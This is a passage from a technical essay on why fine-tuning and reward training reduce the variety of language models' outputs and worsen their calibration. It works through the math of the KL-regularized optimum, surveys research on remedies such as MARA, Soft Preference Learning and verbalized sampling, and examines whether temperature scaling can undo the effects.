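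This result applies to fine-tuning on samples from the desired distribution. The Think line was trained on two other models' answers, so more examples would only have brought it closer to their level of variety. A model can also have the right amount of variety but favor the wrong answers. For example, a model that gives 90% of its probability to the answer that only 10% of people choose has a ratio of exactly 1.

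## Why reward training concentrates probability

Supervised fine-tuning accounts for much of the lost variety, but DPO and reinforcement learning often remove more. This is partly because they share an objective under which the ratio between two answers' probabilities grows exponentially with the difference in their rewards. At common settings, a slight preference among raters can make one of two good answers very rare.

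### The optimum under a KL penalty

Let $\pi_{\text{base}}$ be the model that training starts from and that the KL penalty refers to. In practice this is usually the SFT model, but a base model keeps the example simple. For a prompt $x$ and responses $y$, training looks for the distribution $\pi$ that maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from $\pi_{\text{base}}$. The solution is

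$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, solve the equation for $r$ and substitute the result into the objective. The terms in $\pi_{\text{base}}$ cancel, and the average becomes

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

Training can't change the first term, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. When we compare two answers A and B, $Z$ drops out as well:

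$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(B)} \exp\left(\frac{r(A) - r(B)}{\beta}\right)$$

Suppose a prompt has two acceptable answers, A with a base probability of 0.4 and B with 0.1, and unacceptable answers make up the remaining 0.5. If A and B earn the same reward, the exponential equals 1 and their ratio stays at 4 to 1, whatever β is. If the unacceptable answers score one point lower and β is 0.1, they almost vanish, as intended, and A rises to about 80% and B to about 20%.

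Now suppose that A's reward is 0.5 higher than B's. With β at 0.1, the exponential is $e^5$, or about 148, and the ratio becomes about 594 to 1. B's probability falls to 0.17%, so someone who samples 100 answers probably won't see it. If B's reward were 0.5 higher instead, the ratio would be about 37 to 1 in B's favor. A reward can therefore reverse the base model's ranking, which changing the temperature can't do.

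A reward gap of 0.5, read as log odds as in InstructGPT's reward model, means that 62% of labelers prefer A. Reward training turns this modest majority into a near-certainty that the model will produce A.

### Why the penalty doesn't prevent this

Concentration would be worse without the KL penalty. Korbak and Perez (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that maximizing reward alone leads to a degenerate distribution. With the penalty, the optimum has the form of Bayes' rule, where the base model supplies the prior and $\exp(r/\beta)$ acts as the evidence. On this reading, when β is small, a mild preference counts as overwhelming evidence.

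*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* argued in 2023 that the KL penalty, which ordinary fine-tuning lacks, should keep an RLHF model's entropy close to the base model's. The argument correctly relies on the fact that two distributions with a small KL divergence can't differ much in entropy, though it also warned that the constants in this bound might be too large for it to matter. But the penalty only discourages divergence and doesn't cap it, and collapse can add little divergence. In the example, once the unacceptable answers are gone, dropping B as well adds only 0.22 to the KL divergence. At a β of 0.1, that increases the penalty by 0.022, while replacing B with A raises the reward by 0.1.

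The KL penalty does even less to preserve variety of meaning than variety of wording. Making a model always write one exact text adds to the KL divergence with every token, but training can make every story end at a wedding by keeping the wedding stories in their original proportions and dropping the others. If one in a thousand of the base model's stories ends that way, the divergence is $\ln 1000$, or about 6.9, however long the stories are. OpenAI's two final summarization models had KL divergences of 14 and 18 from their starting point. A divergence of 14 would be enough to take an ending from about one in a million stories to all of them.

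*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) makes the 2023 argument more formally. It proves that the optimum gives every answer some probability if the starting model does, and concludes that collapse is impossible. The proof is right, but the guarantee is very weak, because B still has some probability at 594 to 1.

### A target that is already collapsed

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the usual objective itself leads to lost diversity. Researchers had often treated this loss as a failure of optimization, to be fixed with more exploration or a different penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues use the ratio formula above to show that a perfect optimizer with unlimited computing power would often end up with a single dominant kind of answer. At a β of 0.001, which they describe as common, a reward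 gap of only 0.1 multiplies the better answer's probability relative to the other's by more than $10^{43}$.

β determines which answer dominates when the better answer, B, is less common than A. The two tie at exactly one value of β. If A is four times as common and B's reward is higher by 0.5, that value is $0.5 / \ln 4$, or about 0.36. A dominates above it and B below it, and both are likely only near the tie. A different pair of answers will tie at a different β.

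The case made by GX-Chen and colleagues is weaker when all correct answers earn the same reward, as in mathematics problems scored 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The optimum then leaves the ratio between the probabilities of correct answers unchanged. If the starting model preferred one method of proof by 10,000 to 1, training will never make the other more likely relative to it. The researchers count this as a collapsed target, but reward training didn't cause the imbalance, so "designed to mode collapse" is a strong description of the objective.

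Their own experiment suggests that there is another cause as well. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer 1 or 2 at random and rewarded both answers equally. Across several values of β, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving only one answer, usually 1, which the starting model already favored. With equal rewards, the optimal policy would have kept the starting model's share of 2s.

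Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation based on the path that training takes. They study an idealized learner that adjusts one score per answer, and find that the log of the ratio changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{p_A}{p_B} = p_A a_A - p_B a_B$$

Here $a$ is the advantage, an answer's reward minus the current average. The model produces A more often than B, so A gets more reinforcement and becomes more frequent still. Suppose A and B both earn 1 and a single unacceptable answer earns 0. The advantages of A and B both start at 0.5, but A's score rises four times as fast as B's. When errors have fallen from 50% to 1%, the ratio of A to B has risen from 4:1 to about 30:1. At 0.1% errors, it is about 93:1.

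Their claim that collapse is unavoidable is too strong for this case. The drift slows as errors disappear, because advantages shrink toward zero when nearly every answer earns the same reward. With a KL penalty, the optimal ratio is again 4 to 1, so training for long enough should bring B back. A weak penalty would do this slowly, and developers may well stop training before B recovers.

### Small majorities and random numbers

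Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, state the problem in terms of social choice, the theory of how groups turn individual preferences into a decision. If a share $p$ of raters prefers one answer to another, the optimal probability of that answer is proportional to $\pi_{\text{base}}\, p^{1/\beta}$. They put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, so training raises the raters' shares to between the 10th and 100th power. If the base model has no preference and 80% of raters favor one answer, a β of 0.1 gives that answer a probability of 99.9999%.

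Amplifying the majority preference sometimes improves the answers, because when the minority is mistaken, it works like a vote. In the preference data that Slocum and colleagues used for their chat experiments, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and much of that disagreement may have been noise. But the formula treats mistakes and differences in taste the same way. When raters are split over two synonyms, a slight majority can make the model stop using one of them. The same arithmetic should also make a tuned model overconfident on multiple-choice questions and push it toward majority opinions on contested questions.

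Christiano pointed out in 2022 that reward training has a deeper limitation, because the reward can't depend on how the model's answers are distributed. When many copies of a model are running, or when a user plans to pick the best of several samples, people's preferences do depend on this distribution. Christiano thought RLHF could still reach a sensible random strategy in the limit, but that it might take orders of magnitude more labels.

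To keep two equally good jokes within a factor of two of their original probability ratio at a β of 0.1, their estimated rewards may differ by at most 0.07, which corresponds to a preference of 51.7% to 48.3%. Estimating that gap with a standard error of 0.07 takes more than 800 comparisons of that one pair. A reward model also learns from other pairs, which helps, but nobody collects anywhere near that many comparisons for every pair of jokes.

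Karpathy's labeler has the same difficulty with a request for a random number between 1 and 10, because no number deserves a higher rating than another. Yet 7 may look more random than 5. Suppose the base model outputs each number equally often and raters prefer 7 to each of the other numbers only 55% of the time. At a β of 0.1, the optimal model outputs 7 about 45% of the time, and at 0.01 it almost always outputs 7. Karpathy thought the problem was subtly present in every prompt without a unique answer.

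### A taste for the familiar

So far the direction of collapse depends on whatever raters happen to like. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that raters have a general liking for typical text. (This is a different team from the one behind *NoveltyBench*.) Psychologists have long found that people tend to prefer what is familiar and easy to process, and to believe it more readily. The researchers take a base model's probability for a text as a measure of how typical it is and write the reward as

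$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$$

plus noise, where α is the strength of the bias. Substituting this into the optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{1 + \alpha/\beta} \exp\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Typical answers now gain probability both because the penalty keeps the model close to the base model and because raters prefer them. If A and B are equally good and α is twice β, the exponent is 3 and the ratio of their probabilities rises from 4:1 to 64:1. Among equally good answers, this is the same as sampling whole responses at a temperature of one third.

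To estimate α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, the more typical response tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another.

That is decent evidence that the bias exists, but not that it is strong enough to cause much collapse. With α at 0.57 and β at 0.1, the exponent seems to be 6.7, which would turn a 4 to 1 ratio into more than 10,000 to 1. But the researchers measured typicality as the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole response. For a 100-token response, the matching α is 100 times smaller, so the exponent is about 1.06 and the ratio barely changes. Equally correct responses can also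 differ in quality, and a more predictable one may be more helpful because it is clearer.

The theory also predicts that typicality alone would concentrate a tuned model's probability on the base model's most likely answer, because raising probabilities to a power preserves their order. This fits West and Potts's results on random numbers but not janus's, where the most likely answer changed.

### Asking for a distribution

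Zhang and colleagues also propose a remedy that requires no training, which they call verbalized sampling. If a collapsed model gives the most typical answer to any request, it will give the most typical joke when asked for one, but when asked for five jokes with their probabilities, it should give a typical set of five, which is more varied.

In a test on poems, the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 base model had a diversity score of 45.4%. When asked directly for a poem, the model scored 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO, so SFT removed more diversity than DPO did. With verbalized sampling, the score stayed at about 30% throughout. After DPO, verbalized sampling retained 66.8% of the base model's diversity, compared with 23.8% for direct requests.

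Much of the gain comes simply from asking for several answers at once. Averaged over a range of commercial and open models, the diversity scores were:

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| Five answers in a list | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Five answers with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |

The plain list provides about 60% to 90% of the improvement. Human raters saw a larger advantage for verbalized sampling over the list on poems and stories, but almost none on jokes. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request to list all the answers to simple questions. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers, the plain request covered 92.8% of the correct ones, while verbalized sampling, which also asks for probabilities, covered 87.2%. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, verbalized sampling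 was ahead by about one percentage point.

Asking for a list already calls for variety, so the success of list prompts is weak evidence for typicality bias in particular. It is better evidence that much of the base model's variety can still be recovered after tuning. In the poetry tests, list prompts and verbalized sampling both lowered quality somewhat, mostly in smaller models, although having larger models reason first could reverse the drop.

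### Rhyming poetry

Gwern argued that ChatGPT's verse rhymes because raters favored rhyme, which is easy to judge. This would be an example of rater bias. Gwern later added that the reward model had not learned rhyme in general either, so it could only reward rhymes that the base model had already memorized.

In *Bits of Grass* (2023), Sawicki, Grześ and colleagues asked text-davinci-003, ChatGPT and GPT-4 for 300 poems each in the style of Walt Whitman. Most of the poems were in rhyming quatrains, which Whitman didn't use. Telling ChatGPT and GPT-4 in conversation to avoid rhyme and quatrains usually didn't help. GPT-4 could recite several of Whitman's poems almost perfectly, so it had examples of his style to imitate.

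The researchers then put 17 of Whitman's poems into GPT-4's prompt as examples. Only about 25% of the resulting poems departed from the pattern. A classifier they trained to separate generated poems from Whitman's was still right 99.5% of the time. It was right only 61.5% of the time on poems from a smaller GPT-3 model they had fine-tuned on Whitman, and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

The formula for the optimum shows how the effect of a reward could persist despite 17 examples. Suppose a base model given these examples would write free verse 99% of the time. If rhyme earns an extra 0.5 in reward and β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of rhyme by 148, so 60% of the poems would rhyme.

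Sawicki and colleagues had no base model in the comparison and no access to OpenAI's ratings, so their results show the habit but not its cause. To support his explanation, Gwern pointed to an early version of Anthropic's Claude, which wrote good poetry without the constant rhyming. He suggested that Claude avoided the problem because its training relied on a list of written principles, none of which concerned verse. That would fit his explanation, but the two companies' models differed in many other ways.

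### Collapse without a reward

This mathematics does not apply directly to supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which has no reward and usually no KL penalty. This leaves a large gap in the explanation, because SFT removed more variety than the later stages in both Olmo 3 lines that used it. A model trained on example answers collapses if the examples vary little and it learns them well.

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, fine-tuned models with different training settings and amounts of data. They had a judge model label stories for features such as where the story is set and the main character's name, then measured the entropy of the labels. The better a model predicted held-out examples, the less varied its stories were, and fine-tuning on more examples also reduced variety. Log loss would be expected to have these effects when the fine-tuning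 data are less varied than the base model's output.

It may also explain a pattern in released models. Among Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 base models, larger ones wrote more varied stories, but among the tuned versions variety generally fell with size. Springer and colleagues suggest that larger models fit the narrow data more closely. (The developers' tuned versions had also been through preference training, so this comparison doesn't isolate SFT.)

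A game position can have several optimal moves, which makes it easier to see what the training data leaves out. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on one move per position made models more accurate, but often reduced the variety of their moves more than that accuracy required. Training on several optimal moves per position kept some of that variety, with similar performance. The experiments used small board games and mainly one family of models.

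FeedME, the method used to train text-davinci-002, falls between the two cases because it fine-tunes the model on samples that raters selected. Suppose labelers give A the top rating 62% of the time and B 38%. Keeping only top-rated samples multiplies the ratio of A to B by 1.65, from 4 to 6.6. One round therefore concentrates probability much less than reinforcement learning at a β of 0.1. But ten rounds of sampling, selecting and retraining would multiply the ratio by 148, the same factor as in the worked example. Some compounding is plausible, since the rated samples came mostly from earlier tuned models.

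Springer and colleagues propose a remedy for narrow examples. They put short annotations, such as the topic and the people involved, in front of each document during base training. During fine-tuning the model also sees annotations but learns only from its errors on the answer, so it should keep the wide range of topics from base training while learning how an assistant writes. To respond to a prompt, it generates an annotation and then an answer to match. On stories, this closed about 85% of the gap in variety between a 2.5-billion-parameter fine-tuned model and its base. But developers have to annotate the base model's training data, so they can't apply the method to a model they already have.

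### Changing the rewards or the penalty

The most direct way to fix reward training is to choose a better target. GX-Chen and colleagues do this with mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), which rescales the rewards. MARA treats every answer above some reward threshold as good enough, takes the most probable of these as an anchor, and raises the rewards of the others until all have the same optimal probability. In the example, if A and B both pass the threshold, B's reward becomes A's plus $0.1 \ln 4$ (about 0.14), which makes the ratio of their optimal probabilities 1 to 1.

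When they applied this to the task with the numbers 1 and 2, many runs learned to output both numbers almost equally often while still formatting the answer correctly. They also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter chat model on ordinary conversations and tested it on creative questions. GRPO and RLOO are standard reinforcement learning algorithms. The quality score comes from a reward model not used in training.

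| Training | Quality | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 0.41 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.50 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.51 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, usual KL penalty | 1.45 | 0.54 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL penalty | 1.60 | 0.57 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA improved quality and wording, but variety of meaning stayed below that of the untrained model. The number of distinct answers has a standard error of about 0.25, so only the last row clearly differs from the others, and ordinary training had hardly reduced the number. On two drug-design tasks, MARA found between 4% and 12% more high-scoring molecules, but their structures were not consistently more varied. MARA's target also does not reflect differences in quality above the threshold, so a bizarre answer that a flawed reward model scores above it gets as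 much probability as a good one.

Slocum and colleagues change the penalty instead. The KL penalty combines two terms, one that rewards entropy and one that rewards staying close to text the starting model finds likely. Ordinary RLHF gives both the weight β. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives the entropy term a separate weight $\lambda$, and the optimum becomes

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{\beta/\lambda} \exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\lambda}\right)$$

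Doubling the entropy weight to 0.2 reduces the ratio between A and B to its square root, from 594:1 to about 24:1. It does the same to every pair of answers, including pairs with bad answers. Suppose the unacceptable half of the base model's output consists of 500 equally likely answers, each scoring one point below A. Doubling the weight raises their combined share from 0.006% to about 14%.

The measured results show the same trade-off. In chat tests with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, Soft Preference Learning balanced quality and diversity better than DPO at raised temperatures on all nine combinations of measures. Quality still fell as diversity rose, but the text didn't become nonsense as it did at high temperatures. On mathematics, ordinary DPO remained best for easy and medium problems, while Soft Preference Learning helped on hard ones when the model had many attempts. On the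 hardest school arithmetic problems, it beat DPO by 10% when both had 128 attempts, and it needed 84 attempts to match DPO's result with 128.

Sinha and colleagues propose inverse probability scaling, which divides an answer's reward by its frequency in the current batch, so a common answer no longer gets more reinforcement for being common. On a toy grid with four equally good regions, GRPO settled on one, while the corrected version covered all four and came about nine times closer to the intended distribution. In a four-dimensional version of the grid, the error fell by only about 30%. The method needs a way to tell when two outputs count as the same answer. This is easy for numbers, but two stories almost never match word for word, so applying the method to stories would first require a definition of what makes two stories the same.

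Researchers disagree about whether the direction of the KL divergence matters. *Beyond Mode Collapse* argues that the usual direction, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, reinforces the first good solution that training finds, and tries to match a target distribution using the forward direction instead. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) also recommends alternatives to the usual penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the usual direction makes a model pick one peak only if the model is too simple to represent several, and that large networks are not. They also show that using the forward divergence as the penalty changes the optimum without guaranteeing variety. If A and B earn equal rewards, their ratio is still 4 to 1. If A earns 1, B earns 0.5 and the unacceptable answers earn 0, a forward penalty with β at 0.1 gives a ratio of about 51 to 1. This is much less skewed than the 594 to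 1 under the usual penalty, but B is still rare, and nearly 5% of the answers are now unacceptable.

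## Calibration, and whether collapse is only a lower temperature

If preference training only lowered a model's temperature, raising the temperature would restore the lost variety and correct the model's overconfidence. The second effect is easier to test, because researchers can compare the model's confidence with its accuracy on questions with known answers.

### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. To express this as one number, researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers $n_b$ in each bin:

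$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\text{confidence}_b - \text{accuracy}_b\right|$$

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It is 90% confident on 50 of them and gets 40 (80%) right. It is 60% confident on the other 50 and gets 35 (70%) right. Both bins are off by 10 points, so the ECE is 0.10. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) also reports the signed average gap, which is positive for an overconfident model. Here it is zero because the errors in the two bins cancel.

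The ECE depends on how the researchers choose the bins, so figures from different studies are only roughly comparable. A low ECE also doesn't mean the confidence is useful. A model that reports 75% for every answer and gets 75% of them right has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help a user tell which answers are wrong. Another measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, and assigning confidence at random gives an AUROC of about 0.5.

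### Why log loss favors calibration and rewards do not

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a short argument for why base models should be calibrated. Take a set $A$ of possible outputs, multiply the model's probability for each of them by a factor $s$, and rescale everything so that the probabilities add up to 1. If $q(A)$ is the probability that the model gives to the set and $p(A)$ is its true frequency, the average log loss (in natural logarithms) changes at the rate

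$$\left.\frac{dL}{ds}\right|_{s=1} = q(A) - p(A)$$

If the model gives the set too much probability, the slope is positive, so a slightly smaller $s$ would lower the loss. Training should make this easy change. For example, a model that is 70% confident on a group of yes-or-no questions but right on only 60% of them has an average loss of about 1.004 bits per question. Lowering its confidence to 60% reduces the loss to 0.971 bits.

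A reward for right answers has the opposite effect. Suppose the model can't tell these questions apart, so its favorite answer gets an average reward of 0.6 and the other answer 0.4. Without a KL penalty, the best policy is to give the favorite every time. With a β of 0.1 and a starting model that splits its probability 60 to 40, the optimum multiplies the odds by $e^2$, which raises the favorite's probability to about 92%, although it is still right only 60% of the time. This helps someone who wants one answer, since the share of right samples rises from 52% to 58%, but the user can no longer judge from the probabilities how much to trust that answer.

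### RLHF models on multiple-choice tests

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested this at Anthropic by giving multiple-choice questions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters and measuring the probability of each answer's letter. The larger base models were well calibrated across a wide range of subjects, especially when the prompt included a few solved examples. Models that Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless were very overconfident. Sampling at a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected the overconfidence on three sets of questions. At that temperature, a model that would otherwise give one of four options 90% and split the rest evenly gives that option 55%.

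Kadavath and colleagues called the experiment quick and gave it one paragraph of a long paper. They found the overconfidence unsurprising, because reinforcement learning tends to "collapse" a model's predictions toward whatever earns the most reward. They also noted that in an earlier test of gender bias, RLHF models had scored much like a base model at a lower temperature. They warned that more intensive training might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature could not fix.

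Kadavath and colleagues published in July 2022, two months before *Simulators* and four months before *Mysteries of mode collapse*. So janus was not the first to report that tuning concentrates a model's probabilities, to call this "collapse", or to discuss describing it as a lower temperature. Kadavath and colleagues also studied a model that had gone through RLHF, which janus's model had not. Janus added observations of the behavior in open text, including its spread to stories and the return to a stock ending after an edit.

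OpenAI found the same loss of calibration in a much stronger model. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) plots GPT-4's confidence against its accuracy on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The ECE was 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 after post-training. These figures cover the probabilities of all four options, not just the top answer. If a model gives its top answer too much probability and the other three too little by equal amounts, including all four halves the measured error, so the post-trained GPT-4 may have been overconfident in its top answers by about 15 percentage points.

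The tuned model had not forgotten the material. OpenAI reports that the two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice exams it tried, and that RLHF greatly improved GPT-4's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. A model can therefore become more truthful and less calibrated at the same time. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) repeated the comparison with Llama 2, using the publicly available 70-billion-parameter base model, and also found worse calibration in the chat version.

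### What a temperature can repair

A temperature of 2.5 worked on multiple-choice questions, while janus tried 1.4 and 1.9 on open text and got first the same answer and then nonsense. Both results can be right, although they seem to contradict each other.

Multiple-choice calibration is averaged over many questions. If a model is about equally overconfident on most of them, a single temperature will correct the average, even if tuning has also changed which options the model prefers. Correcting calibration this way therefore doesn't show that tuning only multiplied the logits by a constant, which Christiano had suggested might be roughly true.

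Output length also matters. On a multiple-choice question, a higher temperature moves probability only among the listed options, but in open text it makes nonsense tokens more likely at every step. Suppose the chance of an unusable token rises from 0.1% to 2%. This hardly affects a one-token answer, but the chance that a 200-token text contains no unusable tokens falls from 82% to 2%.

Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, turned this into a theorem. At any temperature $t$, it puts an upper limit on both the quality of a model's texts and their coverage, meaning the share of good texts that the model can produce. For texts of $L$ tokens, both limits are proportional to

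$$\frac{\text{number of acceptable texts}}{V^L}\; e^{ZL/t}$$

where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary and $Z$ is the largest difference between two of the model's logits. As the temperature rises, the exponential approaches 1, which leaves the share of acceptable texts among all possible strings of tokens. That share is tiny. For programming problems, Verine and colleagues estimated that the most likely tokens making up 90% of the probability at each step were only 0.03% of the vocabulary. For stories it was about 4%.

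In their experiments, raising the temperature gave little or no extra coverage on programming-contest problems and stories before coverage began to fall. On the programming problems, they measured coverage as the gain from 100 attempts instead of one. This measure is imperfect because it shrinks when a model gets better at solving problems on the first attempt, and because retrying the same idea can also succeed by luck. But the same pattern appeared in small models that they had fine-tuned with ordinary log loss. High temperatures can therefore fail without preference training, so janus's failed repair is by itself weak evidence about what the tuning had done.

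The details of janus's test also count against pure scaling, separately from the changed rankings of random numbers, though they come from only one prompt. If tuning had only multiplied every logit by $k$, sampling the tuned model at temperature $T$ would be the same as sampling the base model at $T/k$. The tuned model wrote nonsense at 1.9, while base models write sensibly at 1, so $k$ would have to be below 1.9. Sampling the tuned model at 1.4 would then match sampling the base model at 0.74 or higher. A base model should still answer "Are bugs real?" in several different ways at that temperature, but the tuned model kept giving its stock reply, so no value of $k$ fits both observations well.

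Xie, Chen and colleagues (*Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, 2024) also found that one temperature isn't enough for good calibration. They trained a small addition to the model that predicts a separate temperature for each token. This improved the calibration of RLHF models by 10% to 50% over earlier methods on three benchmarks, which suggests that tuning makes a model overconfident by different amounts on different tokens.

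### Sharpening whole answers

There is a better version of the temperature explanation. The reward in RLHF applies to a complete answer, so training can sharpen the distribution over complete answers, and this differs from lowering the temperature at each token. Slocum and colleagues write the two operations as

$$\text{per token: } \prod_i \frac{\pi(y_i \mid y_{<i})^{1/t}}{Z(y_{<i})} \qquad\qquad \text{whole answer: } \frac{\pi(y)^{1/t}}{Z}$$

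On the left, the program rescales the probabilities after every token. On the right, it does so once, over all possible answers.

Suppose a base model starts its answer with "Yes" 40% of the time and then always continues the same way. The other 60% of the time it starts with "No" and gives one of ten equally likely explanations, so each complete "No" answer has a probability of 6%. Applying a temperature of 0.5 to each token raises the probability of "No" to 69%. Applying it to whole answers instead raises the probability of "Yes" to 82%, because the one "Yes" answer is much more likely than any single "No" answer.

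The usual per-token temperature setting can't restore the original model from the second one. It would have to lower "Yes" from 82% to 40%, but temperature never changes which token is more likely. A whole-answer temperature of 2 would restore the original exactly, but ordinary samplers don't offer one because it would require the probabilities of all possible answers. On a multiple-choice question, the whole answer is one letter, so the two kinds of temperature are the same. This explains why a single setting could work for Kadavath and colleagues but fail in open text.

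Raters' bias toward typical text would sharpen whole answers in this way. Soft Preference Learning approximately reverses the effect, because giving entropy twice the usual weight acts like applying a whole-answer temperature of 2 to a DPO model. Slocum and colleagues illustrate the difference with two-sentence stories about a doctor. The ordinary DPO model names the doctor Amelia in both examples. At a per-token temperature of 1.4, one story is readable and the other breaks down into code fragments. With Soft Preference Learning, the doctors have different names and patients, and the text stays mostly readable.

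Even whole-answer sharpening can't fully explain text-davinci-002, because it would have kept the base model's favorite random number.

Verine and colleagues conclude that developers should train for coverage and lower the temperature afterwards if they want higher quality. One of their training losses gives more weight to tokens to which the model assigns a low probability. At the setting they used for stories, a token with a probability of 1% counts about six times as much as one with a probability near 100%. Another loss raised the coverage of a 1-billion-parameter model's stories from 8.9% to 12.6% with almost no drop in quality. In an 8-billion-parameter model, a similar loss raised coverage from 4.4% to 26.9%, but the quality score fell from 83 to 57. Training for coverage in this way can also worsen calibration, because these losses are not proper scoring rules. A perfect model trained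 with the first would reproduce its data at a temperature of 1.4, so it would be underconfident.

### Calibration over meanings

Multiple-choice questions are a narrow sample of what people ask. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested calibration on open-ended questions, where the same answer can be worded in many ways. They sampled 50 answers to each question at temperature 1, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean "Paris", the confidence is 70%.

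More than 650 evaluations tested models of up to 72 billion parameters on trivia and mathematics questions. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, including those with under a billion parameters. Tuned models were often overconfident.

Their explanation extends the argument from log loss. A model that is overconfident in a meaning could lower its loss by making all phrasings of that meaning less likely. To do so, it must be able to predict, before writing its first word, how likely it is to give each answer. The researchers tested this by training a small add-on to predict the distribution of a model's answers from the question alone. Models whose answer distributions were easy to predict this way were also better calibrated.

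Reasoning before answering violates this condition, because a model usually can't predict the result of a long calculation before working through it. On school arithmetic, base models that reasoned first were underconfident, because their most common answer was almost always right but had only a weak plurality of the samples. If 30 of 50 samples agree, this measure puts the model's confidence at 60%, even if such answers are right nearly every time. Some loss of variety would then improve calibration.

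Nakkiran and colleagues also found that the base and SFT versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model were better calibrated than the version that had also gone through DPO. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on identical data with different methods. SFT gave well-calibrated confidence, while DPO and reinforcement learning made the model overconfident. The DPO runs on classification tasks paired the correct label with a random wrong one, which rewards a wider gap between them however hard the question is.

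This contrasts with the Olmo 3 results, where SFT removed more variety than any later stage. The two findings come from different models, but they are compatible, because training on uniform stories needn't change a model's confidence when it names a capital city. Loss of variety and loss of calibration can therefore come from different stages of training.

Not every study finds that post-training harms calibration. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) compared base and post-trained Qwen3 models of several sizes, using three measures of confidence. The post-trained models had lower ECE and higher AUROC on all three. This result conflicts with other work on Qwen models. The effect evidently depends on the training recipe and on how researchers measure confidence, so preference training does not always worsen calibration as it did for GPT-4.

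### Repetition, overconfidence and tone

Repetitive output, overconfidence about facts and a confident tone are easy to confuse. For example, text-davinci-002 gave nearly the same answer about bugs every time, so its entropy was low, but its tone was noncommittal because it said there is no one answer.

A model can also sound confident when its answers vary between samples. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong, without any sign of doubt. A program that sampled 50 answers would have found low agreement and could have reported low confidence.

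Calibration is also different from truthfulness. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a calibrated base model must sometimes invent facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. The minimum rate is roughly the share of such facts that appear only once in the training data, so if 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A base model that has no information about a person's birthday can be perfectly calibrated by giving every date an equal probability, but almost every date sampled from it will be wrong.

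A model can avoid these errors by limiting what it outputs. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalizes beyond its training data must either produce invalid outputs or miss part of the valid range, a failure known in that work as mode collapse. The result doesn't establish how much variety developers must give up in practice, but it does mean that reducing errors may require some narrowing.

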